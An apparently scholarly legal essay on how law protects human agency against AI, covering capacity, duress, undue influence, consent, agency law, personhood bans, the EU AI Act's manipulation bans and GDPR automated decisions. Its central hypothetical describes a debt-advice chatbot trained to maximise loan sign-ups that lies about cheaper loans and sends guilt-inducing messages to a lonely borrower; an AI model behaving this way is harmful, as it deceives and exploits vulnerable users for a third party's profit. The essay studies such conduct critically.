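Criminal law requires the least agency. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for US states. Under the code, a person is guilty of an offence only if their conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something they were physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis do not count as voluntary, but habitual movements do. The doctrine requires little more than that the person moved their own body. If a driver turns left out of habit whenever her navigation app directs her to, each turn is still a voluntary act.

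An earlier voluntary act can be enough for criminal liability, even if the person had no control over their body when the harm occurred. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a driver had an epileptic seizure at the wheel and his car killed four children. New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge him because he had chosen to drive knowing that he was prone to seizures. By similar reasoning, someone who hands a dangerous task to software they know to be unreliable may be to blame for the resulting harm, even if they took no action when it occurred.

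The doctrine of mental capacity concerns the ability to decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, adults are presumed to have capacity unless someone proves otherwise. A person lacks it for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Before treating someone as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them, and they may not infer incapacity just because a choice is unwise. In an influential case, *Re C* (1994), a patient with schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. He had delusions of a great medical career, but the judge found that he understood the advice about his leg and barred the hospital from operating without his written consent.

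Under the Act, a person lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment of their mind or brain. A healthy adult who can no longer manage a budget because an app has done it for ten years has no such impairment, so she legally has full capacity.

People with full capacity may still act under threat. English criminal courts accept duress as a defence only if the threat was of death or serious injury, a person of reasonable firmness would have given in, and the defendant had no reasonable way out. They never accept it for murder. Duress is easier to establish in contract law. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), one businessman had threatened to have another killed. The Privy Council, hearing an Australian appeal, released the victim from their deal even though he might have signed anyway for commercial reasons. Someone who claims purely economic pressure must show that it was illegitimate, that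 it caused them to enter the contract and that they had no reasonable alternative.

Duress depends on how someone else has limited the victim's options. Judges used to say that it overbore the victim's will, but a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint does so intentionally and for a good reason. The focus on how the options were limited explains why duress would probably not help a delivery driver who loses pay whenever he leaves the app's route. His options are poor, but if his contract validly allows the deductions, a court is unlikely to call the pressure illegitimate.

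### Trust and information

Undue influence covers people who give way to someone they trust, without being threatened. In English law, a claimant can either prove improper pressure directly or show a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for explanation. In the second case, the other side must then show that the claimant decided freely, often by pointing to independent advice. Courts presume the trust in some relationships, such as solicitor and client.

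In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood whose rules required obedience and restricted her access to outside advice. She gave the mother superior about £7,000 in money and shares. The Court of Appeal found nothing dishonest in the superior's conduct, yet held that the woman could have recovered what remained of the gift if she had not waited so long. A court can therefore find undue influence without bad intent, which makes the doctrine an attractive model for rules on companion chatbots that isolated users come to trust. But a court needs a gift or contract to set aside, so the doctrine would not help a teenager whose only loss is three hours' sleep. A court would also have to decide whether trust in a chatbot counts as trust in the company behind it.

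Informed consent places a duty on the better-informed party. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic patient about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor believed that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby suffered severe injuries. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would.

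The test fits the paid detour well, since most drivers would attach significance to the restaurant's payment. But the doctrine requires both a professional who owes the patient a duty of care and a definite decision for the patient to be informed about. A navigation company does not have that relationship with its users, and nobody asks them to consent to each turn. Drivers would have to rely on consumer law or on the AI Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation.

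### Freedom of thought and the AI convention

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect freedom of thought absolutely. States may restrict how people manifest a religion or belief, but not what they think. By contrast, the European expert group's 2019 guidelines forbid AI systems from manipulating people only if they do so "unjustifiably".

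The content of the right to freedom of thought is uncertain, because courts have rarely had to decide what would violate it. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that it should protect people from having to reveal their thoughts, from being punished for them and from having them impermissibly altered. This leaves open the hardest question, which is what makes an alteration impermissible, since teachers and advertisers alter people's thoughts too. The right also presupposes a boundary between the mind and the world. If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, someone who rewrites it changes what he believes, but a court would probably treat the case as one of privacy or property.

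Human rights treaties bind states. Shany's *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025) describes applying them to private companies as a major challenge, and finds that most international documents on AI are either very general or highly technical. The Council of Europe's draft *Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), written for government officials, notes that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet directly addressed AI's impact on human rights.

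The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is the first international treaty on AI and human rights. Article 7 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the lifecycle of AI systems. The convention's explanatory report describes autonomy as the capacity for self-determination and adds that AI should not diminish people's agency.

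Article 7 comes closer than any other treaty provision to the principle against diminishing human agency, but it contains no test for when a system has diminished someone's autonomy, and it leaves the choice of measures to governments. For companies that are not acting on behalf of public authorities, each state may also choose between applying the convention's obligations and addressing the risks in some other way. A parent who objected to a companion chatbot would therefore depend on whatever law their country had adopted.

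### Supporting a decision or substituting for it

Disability law offers the closest precedent for a rule against replacing human decisions. For centuries, courts placed people they considered incapable under guardians, who could decide where they lived and how they spent their money. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity means both holding rights and being able to exercise them, for example by signing a lease. States must give people access to the support they may need to exercise their legal capacity. Safeguards must ensure that any measure respects the person's will and preferences, is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, is as brief as possible and is regularly and independently reviewed.

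The committee that monitors the convention set out its interpretation in General Comment No. 1 (2014). The comment separates legal capacity from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, and denies that poor skills can justify removing legal capacity. This conflicts with the Mental Capacity Act, which allows others to decide for people who fail its test. The committee identifies substituted decision-making by three features:

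- The law removes a person's legal capacity, even if only for a single decision.
- Someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will.
- The decision-maker follows what others believe to be the person's objective best interests.

In supported decision-making, a person keeps their legal capacity. Supporters may explain options or help the person communicate, and the person can refuse the support, change it or end it at any time. The committee tells states to abolish substituted decision-making and says that offering support alongside it is not enough.

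Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability wants to rent a flat. A supporter might go through the lease with her, explain what happens if she misses a payment and help her put questions to the landlord before she signs it herself. A guardian could sign for her without asking. She might end up in the same flat either way, and the supporter might well do more work than the guardian. Support differs from substitution in whose will guides the decision and who has the authority to make it.

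The main objection is that some people cannot decide even with support. A person in a coma expresses no preference. Someone in a psychotic crisis may reject treatment that they wanted when they were well. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's position could harm such people by denying them care. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they declared that they understood Article 12 to permit substituted decisions in some circumstances.

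The committee replies that when significant efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences, not on the person's best interests. They might consider what the person has said in the past and ask people who know the person well. People can also leave instructions for a crisis in advance, and under the committee's comment they can specify when those instructions take effect and when they lapse.

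This reply only partly succeeds. Someone else still decides for the person in the coma, so "best interpretation" is a constrained form of replacement. It also gives no clear answer when a person's wishes conflict, as when a patient with anorexia wants to live but refuses food. The constraint is still valuable because a relative can challenge an interpretation with the patient's own letters, whereas a view about someone's best interests is harder to refute.

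The committee was writing about guardianship, but its distinction also applies well to software. A program that puts a lease into plain language supports its user, however heavily she relies on it. If it also rejected flats on her behalf without telling her, it would be substituting its decision for hers. The model that Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 is a harder case. It would use a patient's own writings and other personal data to predict what treatment they would want if they could no longer say. Such a model might improve the best interpretation of the patient's will and preferences, but the patient would still not have made the decision.

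### The other meaning of agency

Lawyers also use "agency" for a relationship in which one person acts for another. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which says that agency arises when a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control.

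The principal need not specify everything. In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although the postal service would have cost $75. The assistant probably has authority to spend the money, because the test is whether they reasonably believed the instruction covered it. Agents must also put the principal's interests ahead of their own. If an agent with authority says whom they represent, the resulting contract binds the principal and the third party.

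In agency law, an agent pursues someone else's aims, which is almost the reverse of human agency in the philosophical sense. Confusing the two could mislead drafters. For example, a travel agent might argue that a ban on replacing human agency protects travel agents from booking software, even though customers who book for themselves may gain agency.

Drafters might also equate an AI agent (software that carries out tasks with some independence) with an agent in law, which Desai and Riedl consider a mistake. Software cannot consent to a relationship, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it as it would a person. Desai and Riedl propose using agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, and making loyalty to the user one of the aims of AI training.

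The confusion can also help companies avoid blame. In a 2024 Canadian case, a customer relied on wrong information about fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable.

One part of agency law, the principal's right of control, is useful for judging delegation to AI. According to the *Restatement*, this right presupposes that the principal remains able to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and revoke the agent's authority. Someone who can cancel a budgeting app but can no longer tell whether its budget is sensible has only part of that control.

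### Legal status reserved for humans

Some rules reserve a legal status for humans without regulating who makes decisions. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in an image and named his AI system as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court held that the author of a work under the Copyright Act must be a human being. It relied on provisions that make little sense for a machine, such as those that measure copyright by the author's lifespan. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI. The ruling also does not prevent a studio from replacing its illustrators with AI, though the studio may be unable to claim copyright in images that no human helped create.

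US states have gone further and legislated on legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties. In September 2026, Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, counted four states with laws excluding AI from this status: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. They describe all four laws as bans, but the wording differs:

- **Idaho (2022).** AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", according to the text in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*.
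- **North Dakota (2023).** Legislators removed a similar prohibition from the bill and enacted a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code, as Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, points out.
- **Utah (2024).** Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), government bodies may neither grant legal personhood to AI nor recognise it. The same applies to ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects.
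- **Tennessee (2026).** "Person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine, according to the summary by FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker.

Only Idaho and Utah prohibit AI personhood outright. The other two states define a word in their statutes, which may leave judges more discretion on questions that no statute covers.

Even the laws denying personhood were hard to draft. Idaho's original bill denied it to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Liebman notes that this wording could have affected humans and corporations. The enacted version refers to nonhuman animals and preserves the status of companies that the state recognised before July 2022. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

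More states may follow. Alexander and Caviola count twelve that have considered such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and it was placed on the Senate's agenda in April, the last step listed in PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026). In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a proposal that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

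The best argument for these laws concerns accountability. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents onto their AI, according to the Kiowa County Press article *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) go further and argue that personhood for today's most advanced systems would be unjustified and disastrous. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute.

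Alexander and Caviola reply that such bans are premature. If an autonomous system causes harm that nobody intended, courts may struggle to find a person or company at fault. A system with its own assets and goals could pay damages and might respond to penalties, as corporations do. But Alexander and Caviola accept that existing law can handle the harms caused by today's language models, possibly through strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault. Legislators could extend strict liability to more autonomous systems too, which weakens the case for AI personhood as a way to compensate victims.

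Neither kind of status rule does much to ensure that humans make decisions. A housing office can rank applicants with software that has no legal rights. Alexander and Caviola also note that the state laws leave unclear whether non-persons can run a corporation, which is itself a legal person. An AI system might therefore control a company's property and contracts without having any legal rights.

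### Matching the doctrines to the four questions

This protection is uneven across the four questions about ability, ownership of aims, range of options and authority. Courts usually examine one act, contract or treatment at a time, so none of the doctrines deals well with a person whose skills fade over years of using a product that works as advertised. Most of the doctrines also protect the person who acts, signs or consents. The housing applicant does none of these things when applicants are ranked, and would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on automated decisions.

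| Doctrine | Main question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary act | Ability, in a minimal sense | Whether the person could judge what they were doing |
| Mental capacity | Ability | Skills lost without any impairment of the mind or brain |
| Duress | Range of options | Bad options that involve no illegitimate pressure |
| Undue influence | Ownership of aims | Influence that leads to no gift or contract |
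| Informed consent | Range of options and authority | Relationships without a professional duty to inform |
| Freedom of thought | Ownership of aims | A settled line between persuasion and unlawful alteration |
| Article 7 of the AI convention | Potentially all four | Any test for a breach |
| Article 12 of the disability convention | Authority, with support for ability | A full answer for people whose wishes nobody can establish |
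| Principal and agent | Authority | People affected by the agent who are not its principal |
| Human authorship and personhood bans | Authority, but only over who can hold rights | Who makes the decisions in practice |

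## Control: when influence over a person becomes unlawful

Older doctrines such as undue influence mostly apply after a person has been controlled, when the victim asks a court to undo a gift or a contract. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative and exploitative systems, and authorities can step in before any harm occurs. To apply the ban, they have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and philosophers still disagree about how to do that.

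A hypothetical case can test both the theories and the law. A loan broker earns a commission from lenders on every loan and offers a free debt-advice chatbot, which its engineers have trained only to maximise the number of loans signed. One user is recently divorced, owes €5,000 in rent and bills, and talks to the chatbot most evenings because he has hardly anyone else to talk to. A credit union would lend him the money at 12% a year, but the chatbot steers him to a lender that charges 45%. Over three years of monthly repayments, he will pay about €4,200 in interest instead of €980.

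### Five kinds of influence

The chatbot could influence this man's choice in at least five ways:

- **Persuasion** offers reasons that he can assess. The chatbot sets out the full cost of both loans and argues for one of them.
- **Nudging** changes how the options appear but leaves them all open. The chatbot lists the credit union's loan first.
- **Deception** creates a false belief. The chatbot tells him that no cheaper loan is available.
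- **Manipulation** exploits a weakness in his judgement. When he hesitates, the chatbot writes that it has been worrying about him all day and would feel so much better if he signed tonight.
- **Coercion** makes refusal costly. The chatbot threatens to tell his employer about his debts.

Joseph Raz distinguished the last two by saying that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Nudging is harder to distinguish from manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when a surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) has a good reply. Passengers on a crowded underground train inevitably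 bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, the broker has to list some loan first, but that doesn't justify ordering the list by commission.

### Rival definitions of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The undisclosed commission fits this definition well. But a teenager who persistently nags for a new phone hides neither the pressure nor the aim, and most people would still call that manipulative. The broker could also easily avoid the definition by adding a pop-up that disclosed the commission and explained the emotional messages. The influence would no longer be hidden, yet a lonely man might still sign to avoid disappointing the only voice that asks how he is.

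Another common idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, is either too narrow or too broad. On a strict reading, it covers hypnosis and subliminal messages (if they work as well as people imagine) but leaves out guilt trips, because the victim does deliberate, with guilt as one of the considerations. On a looser reading, it covers any non-rational influence, including graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and wearing a suit to a job interview.

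Noggle (1996) argued in *Manipulative Actions* that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. In his account, manipulators try to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. This explains what is wrong with the chatbot's messages even if the man knows about the commission, since guilt about letting down a loan-selling program does not suit the situation. Emotional blackmail is harder for the account to explain. If a man truthfully warns a friend that he will sulk for a month unless she lends him her car, he manipulates her even though she believes nothing false and her annoyance is appropriate.

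Noggle extended the theory in 2025 to cover such pressure, arguing that it works by getting people to act against their better judgement. But the friend may be following her better judgement if she decides that a peaceful month is worth lending the car.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's theory as one that focuses on the influencer. This makes it hard to apply to software, because the 1996 version depends on what the influencer regards as a faulty state of mind. The chatbot may have no view on that, and its engineers may never have thought about guilt. Michael Klenk's theory fits better. He holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method shows those people any reasons. A training process that rewards signed loans, regardless of why people signed, comes close to that description.

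The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against its worst forms. EU legislators took a similar route by leaving manipulation undefined and banning certain techniques when they have certain effects.

### The ban on manipulation, element by element

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to both providers and deployers. It covers only systems that meet every one of its conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each condition, but they don't bind the courts.

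The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and that the European Parliament pushed for the other two. The debt chatbot uses nothing subliminal, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. Its claim that no cheaper loan exists is deceptive. Its messages about worrying are probably manipulative, but the broker could object that nobody designed them, because the chatbot learned in training that lonely users sign more often after reading them.

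The Commission rejects that defence, saying the ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or rewards without any human intending it. This reading stretches the word "purposefully" and is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own advice to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. A court might reject it. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions, but a broker that rewarded only signed loans could hardly claim to have done so.

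Disclosure would not necessarily make the broker's conduct lawful either. Recital 29 of the AI Act, which explains the aims of the ban, includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The Act therefore does not require manipulation to be hidden.

The technique must also have either "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The objective is separate from the system's intended purpose, which EU law defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. Even if the broker's brochure says "debt advice", an authority could treat the training reward as evidence of the objective, or the loan records as evidence of the effect. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot pushes users into strenuous exercise without rest or water. The ban applies even if the provider never intended this, as long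 as some users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, and the provider took no proper precautions.

"Material distortion" comes from consumer law. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, traders materially distort consumers' economic behaviour if they appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to make a transaction decision they would not otherwise have made. The AI Act uses nearly the same wording but covers behaviour of any kind. The Commission therefore draws on the consumer cases. Under these, authorities need to show only that a practice is likely to affect a decision, and even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

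Those cases use the "average consumer" as their benchmark, someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a dispute about a lender that offered insurance alongside personal loans, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this person's decisions. For AI, the Commission suggests using the average member of the group the system targets, or a particular individual if the system tailors its influence. The choice of benchmark could decide the chatbot case. An average adult might compare interest rates before signing, but someone who is behind with the rent and talks to the chatbot every night is less likely to.

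According to the Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the system may affect one's behaviour. The borrower knows about neither the credit union's loan nor the broker's commission. The authority must also show that the technique probably changed his decision. It might not have, for example if the credit union would have turned him down. If the broker's records include a comparison of the chatbot with and without the worried messages, the difference in signed loans is a fair estimate of the distortion.

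Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission lists factors such as severity, scale, cumulative effects, reversibility and the vulnerability of those affected, but sets no monetary threshold. An extra €3,200 in interest could cause a borrower in arrears to lose his home, but would have little effect on a wealthy one. Harm from outside causes that the provider could not reasonably foresee does not count, so the broker might attribute a default to the borrower losing his job, but that would not account for the extra interest.

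### Exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that takes advantage of people who are vulnerable because they are young or old, have a disability or are in "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but it does not require a particular technique or proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's reason is that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

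In its guidelines, the European Commission says that loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it, but that over-indebtedness may be one, even if it is temporary. Article 5(1)(b) therefore protects the man because of his debts, even though the chatbot influences him most effectively through his loneliness. The Commission's closest example is an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at desperate people in low-income postcodes. A broker whose chatbot exists to attract people in debt would find it hard to argue that it had not targeted them.

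If both bans seem to apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the exploitation. Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence if the technique would work on people regardless of their vulnerabilities, and Article 5(1)(b) if the system targets one of the listed groups. Small differences in the facts could change the outcome, as these likely results show.

| Change to the case | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), vulnerability |
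|---|---|---|
| None | Probably applies | Probably applies |
| The user is lonely but has no money troubles | Applies only if the extra interest counts as significant harm | Does not apply, unless his age or a disability is the weakness exploited |
| The chatbot tells the truth and discloses the commission, but still sends worried messages | Arguable, if he cannot resist them | Arguable, and easier to prove |
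| The recommended loan costs only €40 more | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The worried messages steer him to the credit union | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### What the persuasion experiments found

According to the Commission, the influence that Article 5(1)(a) targets is primarily covert. Two large experiments published in 2026 suggest that AI is most persuasive when it argues openly.

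In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it by a further 4.6 points.

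The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it gives. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across the groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information.

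This fits earlier research. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews a large 2025 study, which found that using many facts was a main way AI persuaded people, and that personalisation had only small effects. However, another team had found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles worked better.

The last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments is the closest to the debt chatbot because it involved real money. After talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The effects faded with time. In the opinion studies, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.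 This fading matters a great deal for an election or a savings plan, but it is less help to someone who signed a three-year loan on the first evening.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on covert influence in everyday chatbot use. The researchers built a chatbot platform, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

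Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks it had raised the topic with only a third of the users in the covert group, and the topic never came up for 40% of them, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But if the entire covert effect came from the other 60%, their attitudes would still have moved by an average of only about 0.06 standard deviations.

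A smaller test within the same study is more relevant to the debt chatbot. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. These conversations moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot, and a good part of the effect remained three weeks later. Slanted advice therefore seems to work much better when people have come to discuss the subject. Users of a debt-advice chatbot raise the subject themselves every evening, so the study's main result probably understates how much the broker could influence them.

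### Whether the ban targets the wrong influence

The Commission treats transparent persuasion with accurate information as lawful, although these results suggest that a legislator who wanted to limit AI's power over people might start by restricting long, open, fact-filled arguments. Velez and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about open persuasion because, they argue, a company would need it to change many minds, and it is easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash from users.

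One reply is that whether an influence is wrong need not depend on how strong it is, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who manipulates a friend into sticking to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. The result is good, but it would plausibly have been better to achieve it without manipulation. A strong argument can change someone's mind and still leave them free to check it, answer it or ignore it. On this view, the law should judge how an influence works, so 21 points of honest persuasion may be less objectionable than one point of trickery.

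This argument is convincing as ethics, but it only partly defends the EU's ban, which depends on effects. Article 5(1)(a) does not cover a covert technique that distorts nobody's behaviour, or distorts it harmlessly, however disrespectful the technique is. If the law were about the wrong done to the person, it would not need a threshold of significant harm.

A better defence is that a small average effect can still mean serious harm to some people. If the broker's chatbot had 100,000 users and its covert tactics led one in a hundred to take the expensive loan, 1,000 people would pay an extra €3.2 million between them.

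The ban also covers some open persuasion, because deceptive techniques do not have to be covert. This matters because Hackenburg and colleagues found accurate and inaccurate claims about equally persuasive. A chatbot that persuades someone with false statements could fall under Article 5(1)(a) if serious harm is likely. But the Commission allows for accidental factual errors by AI systems, provided that the provider warns users, builds in safeguards and keeps the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. A chatbot that overwhelms someone with 37 true but one-sided claims would probably remain lawful, although one could argue otherwise from the consumer cases on misleading presentation.

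### Whether the harm threshold is too high

In the doctoral law thesis *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) argues that the ban is too narrow. In Boine's view, EU law relies on mistaken assumptions about human rationality and free will, and so misses many manipulative practices. Boine links these gaps to real harm from AI companions, from emotional distress to severe psychological manipulation.

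The Commission's own examples partly support the criticism. A companion app that uses a human-like personality to keep people engaged is banned only if it is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The Commission also concedes that psychological harm is hard to measure, may build up slowly and may not be apparent at first. Recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time, but someone still has to prove them. A person who gradually starts asking a chatbot about every financial decision may have lost a good deal of agency long before anyone can document an injury.

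Defenders of the threshold reply that without it the ban would catch ordinary advertising. A perfume advertisement that associates a scent with romance gives nobody a reason to buy the perfume, and many companies now use AI to choose which advertisement each person sees. Under the broader philosophical definitions, much of this counts as manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen even includes some of the small tactics people use to put each other at ease, and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad. It would be absurd to punish all of that with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

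The argument shows that the ban needs some limit, but not that the limit has to be significant harm. Recital 29 already says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The Commission also acknowledges that consumer law has no significant-harm threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has applied to misleading and aggressive selling for nearly two decades, and companies still advertise perfume. An authority could use the directive against the broker even if the false claim about cheaper loans cost each borrower only €40.

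Consumer law may soon go further. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive with a regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Its targets include manipulative interfaces and addictive design. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances but question the proposal's scope, its coherence and how well it would protect people in practice. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions.

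The AI Act's high threshold leaves a limited gap for commercial chatbots, because consumer law covers much of what falls below it. The gap is wider where nobody is selling anything. If an employer's scheduling assistant plays on nurses' guilt to get them to give up their days off, consumer law does not apply, and the AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if the harm is significant.

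## Replacement: when a system decides instead of a person

A ban on manipulation does not apply when software makes a decision itself without influencing anyone. People use the word "replacement" for at least four changes. When a bank's software refuses a loan, it replaces a single decision. When a clinic offers patients a chatbot where it used to employ a therapist, the chatbot replaces a professional role. A companion chatbot replaces a relationship when a widower talks to it every evening and stops calling his friends. Translation software replaces an occupation if it leaves translators too little paid work to live on.

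Most of the law on replacement concerns single decisions. A few recent statutes reserve roles for humans, while relationships and occupations have almost no protection. The rules on decisions are all difficult to apply because an organisation can let software decide and have an employee sign the result. Legislators and courts therefore have to settle how much the employee must contribute before the decision counts as human.

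### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

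If "solely" is read literally, a company could avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on the system's decisions. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her her score and a rough outline of how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

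The Court disagreed with that last point. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score affected people significantly. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is therefore an automated decision. The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank had taken a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation of how the score worked, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally didn't know.

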